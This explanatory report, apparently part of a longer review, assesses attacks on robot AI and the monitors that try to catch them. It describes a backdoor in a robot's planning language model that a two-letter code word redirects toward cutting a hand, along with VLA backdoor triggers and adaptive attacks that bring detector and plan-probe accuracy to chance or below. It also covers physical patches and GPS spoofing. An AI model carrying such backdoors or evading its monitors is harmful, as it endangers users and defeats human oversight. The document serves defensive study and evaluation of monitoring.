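MuTRAP, an attack that researchers at Binghamton University and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2026, targets a robot's planner. Channel 24's *Інженери змогли обманути робота так, щоб той відрізав пальці користувача* describes the demonstration. The team planted a backdoor in the language model that planned for a wheeled robot with arms, then asked the robot to bring an apple to a chopping board and cut it. When the request ended with a two-letter code word, the model changed only the last step of the plan, from cutting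 the apple to cutting a hand. The robot put the apple down beside a plastic hand, picked up a plastic knife and aimed for the hand.

The video shows that a real robot's arms can carry out a corrupted plan, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. The attack also required access that a passer-by doesn't have, since the team had tampered with the model in advance and could add the code word to the request. A more realistic way in is through a model from an outside supplier, which a robot's maker may install without being able to inspect how it was trained. In the demonstration, the robot made only the movements its owner had asked for until the last step.

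## Can a monitor tell an altered input from a normal one?

Retraining OpenVLA on attacked images gave it only partial protection. A robot's owner might therefore add a monitor that examines each input and stops the robot when one looks altered. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, and the early detectors failed as soon as someone set out to fool them. They failed even though detecting an altered image sounds easier than interpreting it correctly, since a detector doesn't have to work out what the original showed.

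### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors were meant to catch adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Some were neural networks trained to recognise altered images, and others applied statistical tests to the image or to the classifier's internal values.

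One study tested ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The weakest attacker didn't know a detector was present and used a stronger attack than the detector's designers had tried. Even this made six of the ten much less effective than their designers believed. The strongest attacker knew everything about the detector and defeated all ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. An attacker who knew only the type of detector could train a copy, practise on it, and then get past the original.

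One of the detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits from an attacker who did not know about it. When the attacker knew about it, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only 10% larger on average than without the detector. On small colour photographs, even against the unaware attacker, it had to reject 40% of normal images to catch 70% of altered ones.

The detector had learned to recognize images from one attack. Carlini and Wagner found no telltale property shared by all altered images in any of the ten cases, though the detector's designers had assumed there was one. A detection rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security. The detector also has to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector.

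Even an adaptive test can show that a detector is weak but can't prove that it is strong, because a failed attack may just mean the attacker wasn't good enough. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to target a detector often made it look much stronger than it was.

### From a good detector to a good classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) offers a way to judge claims about a detector without attacking it. He proves that any detector that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon$ can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes of size $\varepsilon/2$.

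A detector here is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. The distance could be the largest change to any brightness value.

Now suppose an attacker has changed $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the result is $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works in two steps:

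1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

A label from step 1 is correct because $\hat{x}$ lies well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The search in step 2 always finds something, because the original image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted image $x'$ before it reaches $x$, but that image can't be far from the original either:

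$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Within that distance the detector gives either the correct label or none. It gave $x'$ a label, so the label is correct. Engineers use the same argument to show that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

The search makes this classifier too slow to use. If each value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can change by up to four levels either way, the number of images to search has more than 140,000 digits. But Tramèr argues, without claiming proof, that even a slow classifier of this quality would likely be a breakthrough, because the robust classifiers that researchers know how to build seem to be limited by a lack of training data rather than computing time.

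He then worked out what 14 published detectors implied. In 12 cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector supposedly kept 75% accuracy under changes of a certain size, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes half as large. The best real classifier managed 30%. Another paper claimed good detection of changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With that much freedom, an attacker can replace a 3 with a perfectly ordinary 8, which leaves nothing to detect. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. (The comparison uses the best classifiers of 2022, and better ones would narrow the gap.)

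The reduction makes such claims suspicious but doesn't disprove them. Good detectors may well exist, since people recognise objects despite small changes to an image. The reduction also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$, so detection is somewhat easier than classification. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On one set of photographs, the best guaranteed classifier withstood changes of four brightness levels on 39% of images, and a guaranteed detector withstood changes of eight levels on 37%.

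The proof does not cover adversarial patches. If an attacker adds one small patch and then a second one elsewhere, the total change is no longer one small patch, so the step that adds the two distances fails.

Tramèr states the result for labels, but a robot policy outputs movements. The same steps work if "correct" means, say, within a centimetre of the right movement. More importantly for robots, a monitor can read more than the image. If it also reads joint angles that the attacker can't change, the reduction implies only that a robust policy exists that reads them too. Such a policy may be much easier to build than one that relies on the image alone.

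### Checking a robot's plan

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect an attack by checking the plan that DeepThinkVLA writes. They call their monitor a plan-action consistency probe, but half of its score depends on whether the plan names the same object as the owner's instruction. The rest depends on the direction of motion, the state of the gripper and whether the plan is well formed.

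They measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows how the detection rate rises with the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen attacked run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

The probe's AUC was 0.996 when an attacker corrupted the plan to name the wrong object, but 0.493 when the attacker also took account of what the probe checks. In live runs, the probe flagged 98.9% of runs under the first attack and 5.5% under the second, slightly below its 6.3% false-positive rate on normal runs. Both attacks lowered task success by about 8 percentage points. A more thorough adaptive attack brought the AUC down to 0.259, so the corrupted plans usually looked more normal to the probe than genuine ones.

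Small changes to the camera image evaded the probe without being adapted to it, and the highest AUC against them was 0.692. The policy derives both its plan and its movements from the same altered image, so both can be wrong and still agree. A drone swarm has the same problem when a spoofer shifts every drone by the same distance.

Trinh and colleagues then added a second signal, a measure of how unusual each movement is compared with normal runs of the same task. They aimed for false alarms in 8% of runs and tried several weightings of the two signals. The table shows three of these weightings under the white-box image attack. Without a monitor, the policy succeeded in 49.8% of the attacked runs.

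| Signal | Normal runs flagged | Attacked runs flagged | Attacked runs that succeeded without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 3.7% | 4.2% | 48.8% |
| Plan and movement equally | 8.5% | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| Movement only | 3.5% | 19.8% | 42.2% |

No weighting could have raised success above 49.8%, because the team applied the monitor to recorded runs and counted every flagged run as unsuccessful. A flag could therefore only lower the number of successes.

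With equal weights, the monitor flagged about 40% of the attacked runs that failed and 15% of those that succeeded. For an arm that holds a knife, stopping 40% of the failures might be worth the lost work. But the attack in these runs wasn't designed to evade the monitor, and detection got worse when the attack took the movement signal into account.

In one version of the study's comparison, the combined monitor had a misleading advantage of 24.6 percentage points over the plan-only one. The plan-only monitor had a badly chosen threshold and stopped between 40% and 67% of normal runs. The advantage disappeared when both monitors had the same target for false alarms.

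### Signals that a photograph lacks

A robot's monitor can check an image against other evidence, whereas a detector of altered photographs has only the image itself. The robot receives a stream of images, measures how its own joints move, and acts on objects that respond in predictable ways. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may have to keep all of this consistent for the whole task.

Several recent monitors use these signals. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, compare changes in the camera image with the arm's movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate how far a policy has got with its task. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector for backdoors. All three report good results:

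| Monitor | Signal | Data | Main result | False alarms | Adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Camera motion compared with joint readings and actions | 40 simulated tasks, 2,000 runs per condition | Success under an overlaid pattern rose from 49.3% to 90.3% | No rate given | No |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Task progress, read from the policy's internal values | 600 simulated runs and 120 on a real arm | Caught 64% of simulated failures by the end of the run | 5% | No attacker at all |
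| *TMT* | The policy's internal values and how they change between layers | Seven simulated tasks and two real ones, none used to fit the detector | Caught 74% to 100% of triggered runs in simulation | 0% to 8.6% | No |

### Does motion expose a false image?

Yu and colleagues built software that uses joint readings and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in the next image, then checks whether the image changed accordingly. They ran it alongside the policy π0 and tested four disturbances: a frozen image, images that arrived three frames late, a pattern laid over part of the image, and a gradual drift in the policy's movements.

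The frozen image gives the clearest evidence that motion helps the monitor. The joint readings contradict the camera because the arm is moving while the picture stays still. The monitor stopped all 2,000 of these runs, after an average of two further actions. With stopping turned off, the arm continued for another 259 actions.

When images arrived late, the monitor raised the success rate from 76.2% to 86.0%. A simpler monitor that paused whenever the images were old never completed a task, because the images stayed old. When movements drifted, the monitor raised the success rate from 83.1% to 90.1%, but replanning more often achieved 89.9% without any monitor.

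The large gain against the overlaid pattern depends on how the researchers produced that pattern. It was partly transparent, stayed in the same place in the image and appeared only after the run had begun, so the software could detect a new, fixed region and use earlier images to reconstruct what it covered. A printed patch is opaque, so this method can't recover what it hides. A patch lying on the table also moves across a wrist camera's view as any real object would, so the camera images match the joint readings and a motion check would not reject them.

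An attacker who controls the camera feed can also show false images that follow the arm's real movements, as illusory attacks do. The arm's motion makes it harder to replay old images, but it offers little protection against a misleading physical object in the scene.

The study gives no false-alarm rate. Without any disturbance, the success rate was about 93% both with and without the monitor, so false alarms can't have made many tasks fail. They could still have slowed the arm without lowering the success rate.

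### Does a failing task raise the alarm in time?

A robot can also check the results of its actions. If an attack keeps it from picking up a cup, the task stops progressing, whatever the attack did to the image. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses two such signs of trouble, inconsistent behaviour over time and a lack of progress. Detecting them doesn't require examples of past failures.

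The progress probe looks for the second sign inside the policy. It takes the policy's internal values $z$ at one layer and computes a weighted sum of them, which estimates the share of the task that remains:

$$\hat{\zeta} = w^{\mathsf T} z + b, \qquad s_t = \hat{\zeta} - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to recordings of successful runs. The term in brackets is the share of the task that should remain at time $t$, given that successful runs take $\mu$ on average. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, 25% should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the score $s_t$ is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

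In simulation, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by the halfway point, and 64% by the end. An alarm this late is useful when a robot gets stuck, but not when an arm drops a knife early in the task.

Memory seems to help detectors catch failures earlier. In the same tests, a detector with memory of earlier moments caught 37% of failures by the halfway point, compared with 8% for a similar detector without memory. Unlike the progress probe, both detectors needed examples of failed runs for training. But comparing moments isn't enough by itself. A method from Agia's dissertation checks whether successive chunks of planned movement agree, and when Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to their policy, its AUC was 0.48, about the same as chance.

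On a real arm, the probe distinguished failed moments from normal ones with an average AUC of 0.78 over six tasks, ranging from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The coffee-bean AUC rose to 0.84 when the probe was trained on other tasks. Such a large swing suggests that 20 runs per task are too few to judge the probe on a single task.

All of these were ordinary failures, such as a bad grasp, not attacks. An attack might be harder to notice because the probe reads values that the policy computes from the altered image. If the image makes the policy act as if the gripper already held the cup, the probe may also register progress. A separate sensor that weighs what the gripper holds would not be affected by the altered image.

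Tests on small real cars show a similar difference between attacks from inside and outside the machine. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran several attacks on cars that follow a road by camera and found that each type left a distinct combination of steering error, computing load and frame rate. An image attack computed in many small steps slowed the car's processor because the attacker's software ran on the car's own computer. False lane lines from a projector changed the steering but left the computing load and frame rate almost normal. To recognise that attack, a monitor would need to compare the car's path with the one it should have taken.

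Nguyen and colleagues also cite a finding that an attack can hide objects from a car's detector more than 70% of the time without changing how the car drives. A monitor that checks for effects on driving can safely ignore such attacks, whereas one that inspects every image might stop the car unnecessarily.

### Backdoors that produce sensible behaviour

Attacks that make the robot perform the wrong task well are the hardest for this kind of monitor to detect. *TMT* compares three backdoors in OpenVLA-OFT that have different effects. With BadVLA, a white patch makes the robot fail. With DropVLA, a red dot and the word "carefully" make it open its gripper. With GoBA, seeing a particular object makes it fetch something its owner never asked for.

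Ordinary anomaly and failure detectors had mixed results on BadVLA and did poorly on GoBA. One detector caught every BadVLA run but only 15% of GoBA runs. A robot under GoBA approaches an object, grasps it and carries it smoothly, so no single movement looks wrong. A detector can also score a normal run as anomalous if the task wasn't in its training data. For several detectors, the AUC on GoBA was well below 0.5, which means they tended to score normal runs as more anomalous than triggered ones.

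The new detector looks inside the policy instead. One part learns what the policy's internal representation of its input normally looks like, and another learns how that representation normally changes from one layer to the next. Both learn from runs without a trigger, here on three of ten simulated tasks. On the other seven, the results were:

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs flagged |
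|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% |

The detector reaches these rates only after it has caught one attack on a familiar task, because it uses that attack to choose which layers to watch. Until then, it relies only on the part that examines the input, which caught 15% of DropVLA runs and fewer than 1% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks.

The evidence that looking at earlier steps helps detection is clearer here, though it comes from familiar tasks. When the detector used the previous step as well as the current one, its AUC on GoBA rose from 0.921 to 0.996, and its false-alarm rate fell from 1.6% to 0.6%.

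In a small test on a real arm, the detector caught every GoBA run without a false alarm. A much simpler detector that reads only the robot's joint and gripper state did equally well, so this test doesn't show that a monitor needs to read the policy's internal values. None of the three backdoors was built to evade the detector. An attacker who can alter the model might also be able to make its internal values look normal, and only a test with attacks designed to evade the detector would show how difficult that is.

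A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. An older detector called STRIP had an AUC of 0.94 on GoBA but caught only 4% of triggered runs, because the threshold that suited familiar tasks was wrong for new ones. Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains the GoBA trigger, a detector with the rates in the table raises about 86 false alarms and 0.8 real ones per 1,000 runs. Only about one alarm in 100 is genuine, so an operator may stop checking them.

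If the operator finds the trigger, they may be able to remove the backdoor. *TMT* describes retraining a copy of the policy to act the same whether or not the trigger is in view. Success on the original tasks with the trigger present rose from less than 1% to between 92% and 96%, and success without it changed by about two percentage points at most. But the retraining needs images that contain the trigger, so it can't remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

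## Are these attacks cheap for the harm they do?

Gaps in monitoring matter more if many people can exploit them, and researchers often describe attacks on robots as cheap. Yao and colleagues write that false sensor signals take relatively little effort. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) call printed patches low-cost in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Both descriptions are fair for the equipment, but an attack often requires much more than equipment.

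### What equipment prices leave out

An attacker also has to learn about the target, get close to it, put up with failed attempts and risk getting caught. The swarm attack that Yao and colleagues simulated needs only one spoofer, but the attacker must know the swarm's route, the coordinates of an obstacle along it and the algorithm that keeps the drones in formation. The false signal also has to reach one drone without disturbing its neighbours.

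Attackers often fail to find a working attack even with that knowledge and a simulator to practise in. The team's first search program found one in 49% of missions under one control algorithm and in none under another. An improved version found one in 60% of missions under one algorithm and 87% under the other.

The average cost of one successful attack is roughly

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{E + K}{m} + \frac{A + cL}{p}$$

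Here $E$ is the price of the equipment, $K$ is the cost of studying the target and designing the attack, and $m$ is the number of successful attacks that share this preparation. Each attempt requires $A$ in time and access and succeeds with probability $p$. The attacker has a probability $c$ of being caught on each attempt and would lose $L$ if caught. The second term is divided by $p$ because an attacker needs an average of $1/p$ attempts for each success.

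The price of the equipment is a poor guide to the total cost of an attack. In an invented example, the equipment costs $1,000, the preparation costs $30,000, and each attempt costs $500 and carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. If 80% of attempts work, a single success costs about $33,000 on average, and the equipment accounts for 3% of that. If the same preparation serves 1,000 successful attacks on identical robots, each success costs about $1,900, nearly all of it for access, risk and failed attempts.

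### RAND's attempt to hide a Jeep

The best-known argument that these attacks are not cheap comes from a 2022 report by RAND, an American research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence uses than academic research implies. They argued that such attacks demand too much knowledge, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and work better.

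In their main field test, Zhang and colleagues put printed patches on a Jeep and along its route, then filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three object detectors they targeted. Patches added digitally to images cut detection rates to nearly zero. The printed patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that hiding an object at real surveillance distances would take a patch at least the size of a football field.

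A moving target also has to stay hidden in nearly every frame. If a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames and the failures are independent, a camera that records 30 frames a second will still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That can be enough for tracking software to follow it.

The evidence on how much an attacker needs to know is weaker. In a test on small photographs, a white-box attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data still cut it to 18%. This attacker had to do extra work, such as collecting images and training a substitute model, but the attack was only slightly less effective. Zhang and colleagues caution that the photographs were very uniform, which may have made the substitute unusually good.

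They also compared crude and sophisticated attacks on software that identifies speakers by voice:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude changes did more damage to speaker identification than the calculated noise did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the calculated noise was meant to fool transcription software. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it could fool that software every time, but only when they fed the altered file directly to the model. It stopped working when they played the file into a microphone and sent it by radio.

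Attacks can also lose their value once the defender notices them. In a simulation with radar images, adding reflectors to vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining on such images raised it to 56%. A defender who responds quickly keeps $m$ close to 1, so the attacker has to prepare a new attack each time. But a defender may take a long time to notice an attack whose only effect is to hide something.

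These findings apply less well to robots that work at close range. The wrist camera on a robot arm may be half a metre from a printed patch, so distance does not blur the pattern. Patches have interrupted the operation of real arms. Zhang and colleagues also left out decoys, which make a system detect something that isn't there.

### Printed signs and real cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in which a car misread altered speed-limit signs. Later studies also reported success, but each tested at most one commercial car. Wang and colleagues therefore tried three published attacks on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They used two publicly available models to design patches, stuck the patches to STOP and speed-limit signs, and checked whether each car still displayed the sign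 to the driver.

Of 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks designed on one model and tried on another. One of the three attacks had worked on a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars here.

Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. Three of the four cars still displayed a sign correctly after seeing it for one second and then driving past its position up to a minute later, with the sign no longer there. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could read it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has $n$ independent chances to read a sign and the attack works each time with probability $q$, then

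$$P(\text{hide}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a car remembers any sign it detects and has ten chances to detect one, a patch that works 90% of the time hides the sign throughout in only 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that works 10% of the time fools the car in 65% of them. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

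Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because no attack worked on the one car without it, and the only car on which any attack worked had it. That car missed the STOP sign in every run with two of the six patch designs. An attacker who owned the same model could test a handful of designs in private and use one that worked, so the failed designs would be only a minor setback. The 6.7% is therefore a fair estimate for someone who attacks an unfamiliar car, but too low for someone who can practise on a copy. The tests also covered only attacks that hide signs, and they took place at 5 miles per hour in bright sunshine.

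Some commercial robots have proved easier to attack. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested small drones that follow a person by camera. A pattern printed on an umbrella made the tracking software bring the drone too close, and the attack worked on three consumer drones without any knowledge of their software. Two very light drones crashed in 60% and 80% of attempts. The best pattern had transferred to other tracking models only 18.2% of the time, so in this case the test on models poorly predicted how well the attack would work on products.

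The difference fits RAND's argument about distance, since a following drone flies a few metres from its subject. It also fits the argument about memory, because the attacker has to fool the drone only until it is within reach.

### A jammer, a slow spoof and a printed pattern

Crude attacks are the baseline for judging whether a subtle attack does enough harm to justify its effort. According to Sharifi and colleagues, modest interference can make commercial drones lose their control link or switch to an emergency mode, such as landing or returning home. Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where GPS jamming caused 46 drones to crash. Causing these failures did not require knowledge of a state estimator.

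The amounts of money and time in the table are rough estimates that show only orders of magnitude.

| | Jamming | Slow satellite spoof | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About $100 | $1,000 or more | About $10 |
| Preparation | Hours | Months | Weeks, with a similar model to practise on |
| Access | Within radio range | Within radio range, while tracking the target's movements | A place in the camera's view |
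| Success in tests | Can cut a commercial drone's control link | 81–84% in simulations of a car, with settings from other drives | 2 of 30 combinations on cars, 60% and 80% on two drones |
| Risk of getting caught | Victims notice quickly and can look for the transmitter | Victims may not notice, but the attacker transmits for longer | People can see the print, but the attacker can leave before it works |
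| Usual result | The robot stops, lands or goes home | The robot goes somewhere the attacker chose | The robot fails at its task |

The printed pattern uses the cheapest equipment, but most of the effort goes into finding a pattern that works on the target. A slow spoof takes the most resources overall but gives the attacker some control over where the robot goes, which doesn't help someone who only wants the robot to stop.

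### False positions in the Gulf and the Baltic

Spoofing is common outside the laboratory, but it usually isn't subtle or aimed at a single machine. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf region on 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Some ships' systems placed them at airports, on Iranian land or at a nuclear power plant. By 3 March, the data company Lloyd's List Intelligence had logged 1,735 incidents on 655 ships, most lasting three to four hours.

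These counts combine jamming and spoofing, but the tracks sometimes help separate the two. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships that appeared to sail in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. The tracking company MarineTraffic contrasted this pattern with jamming, which commonly makes ships appear to cluster at a single point.

The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation* reports that the signals may have come from several coastal states, not only Iran, and could have served to complicate strikes by satellite-guided weapons. The ships were not the target, and although a transmitter that affects hundreds of them costs very little per ship, states have resources that a private attacker lacks. The spoofing is also easy for a crew to notice when the chart shows their ship at an airport.

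The interference still slowed traffic through the strait and made it harder for ships to avoid one another. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. It is harder to link interference to particular accidents. Two tankers, the Adalynn and the Front Eagle, collided off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025. Two navigation experts suspected that interference was a factor, while the Front Eagle's operator called the collision a "navigational" incident, according to *How GPS Jamming In The Gulf Is Proving To Be A Weapon* (Singh, 2026).

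In the Baltic, even the type of interference is uncertain. Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian ports entered Estonian airspace 39 times in 2026, and six came down on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit a power station chimney but hurt nobody. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, listed mistakes in route planning and Russian air defences, including electronic interference, among the possible causes, but his account doesn't establish which of them sent any particular drone off course. After a NATO jet shot down a drone in May, Hanno Pevkur, then defence minister, said it was probably a Ukrainian one that had gone astray because of jamming, according to WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026).

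No one has shown publicly that Russia chose where the drones went. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) notes that the diversions could be a by-product of defending the ports, and that flights of up to 1,000 kilometres magnify small navigation errors. UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами* (2026), which relays reporting by The Times of London, presents the opposite view, that Russia uses spoofing to steer drones into NATO countries.

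Few drones stray compared with the number that fly. Finnish forces counted about 2,500 Ukrainian drones near the Gulf of Finland in one week in March, according to Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*. Even if those were the only flights all year, the 39 incursions would be less than 2% of them. This percentage doesn't measure how often the interference works, since a drone that misses its port and falls into the sea is also a success for the defence.

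The few drones that strayed placed heavy demands on the countries they reached. After at least four drones crossed into the Baltic states one night in November, NATO sent up fighter jets and the authorities told people in three countries to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Herem said that keeping Estonia's drone defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people all year. In Latvia, stray drones contributed to the fall of a government, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. Martins Vargulis, a former Latvian defence official quoted by UNIAN, believes such incidents let Russia test NATO's reactions at very low cost, though his view assumes the diversions are deliberate.

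These incidents are good evidence that interfering with satellite navigation can be cheap for the disruption it causes. None of them is a confirmed case of someone leading a chosen machine off course without setting off its monitors, so they are not evidence that slow, targeted spoofing is also cheap for the harm it does. Such cases would be hard to count, though, because a successful one might be mistaken for a navigation error.

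### A hundred false alarms a day

Monitoring creates work for defenders even when nobody attacks. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 10 hours a day, and each robot's monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours of work. The fleet works 10,000 hours a day, so operators face 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If one attack occurs that year, only about one alarm in 36,500 is real, even if the monitor detects it.

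If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than eight hours of staff time a day, or about 3,000 hours a year, to find one attack. Robots also lose working time while they wait. The company will probably raise the alarm threshold, or its operators will start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

The table shows the effect of a higher threshold on the simple drone from earlier sections. The drone receives ten satellite readings a second, its residuals have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the monitor checks each reading separately. The table assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that all 1,000 robots are drones of this kind.

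| False alarms the company accepts | Threshold | Average wait for an alarm, false position moving at 3 m/s | Same, at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot every 100 hours | 5.1 m | 6 seconds | 16 hours |
| One a year across the fleet | 6.8 m | 28 minutes | 29 years |

Even with only one false alarm a year, an alarm would be as likely to be false as real. To reduce false alarms to that rate, the company has to raise the threshold by about a third, which lets an attack that the monitor used to catch in seconds continue for half an hour. The monitor would have missed the slower attack on most flights even at the old threshold. Attacks are therefore easier to hide when they are rare, because an attacker who might have needed to move slowly at the old threshold can now move fast.

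A second, independent check can ease this trade-off. If the robot responds to each alarm by comparing its position with a landmark, and this rules out 99% of false alarms, operators investigate one false alarm a day instead of 100. The company can then keep the lower threshold, provided the second check also detects the real attack.

An attacker may also raise false alarms on purpose. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoys could overwhelm the people who review detections until they have to ignore the system. Such an attack needs no stealth because it relies on the decoys being detected.

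### When stealth is worth its price

Stealth is worth paying for when the attacker needs the robot to keep working. Someone who wants a delivery drone to land at a particular wrong address can't use a jammer, because the drone would stop or go home and its operator would know. Someone who wants a factory arm to make slightly faulty parts for a month also has to avoid detection, because an alarm would end the attack too early.

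A subtle attack also makes more sense against a large fleet of identical robots, because the attacker can reuse the preparation until someone notices. The value of staying hidden therefore grows with the number of robots still to attack. Attackers who have to stay near the robot, such as warehouse employees, have another reason to stay hidden, because an alarm would bring someone to look for them.

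States at war often have less need to hide the interference itself. In the Gulf, the navigation failures were obvious, but it was unclear which countries were transmitting. An attacker who can avoid blame this way gains little from making a false signal look normal.

The harm also depends on the target. If a robot regularly checks its position against a fixed beacon, a slow spoof can move it only a short distance before the check fails, no matter how much the attacker prepared. For many aims, a cruder method is enough. For example, a thief who wants one parcel can block the path of the robot carrying it.
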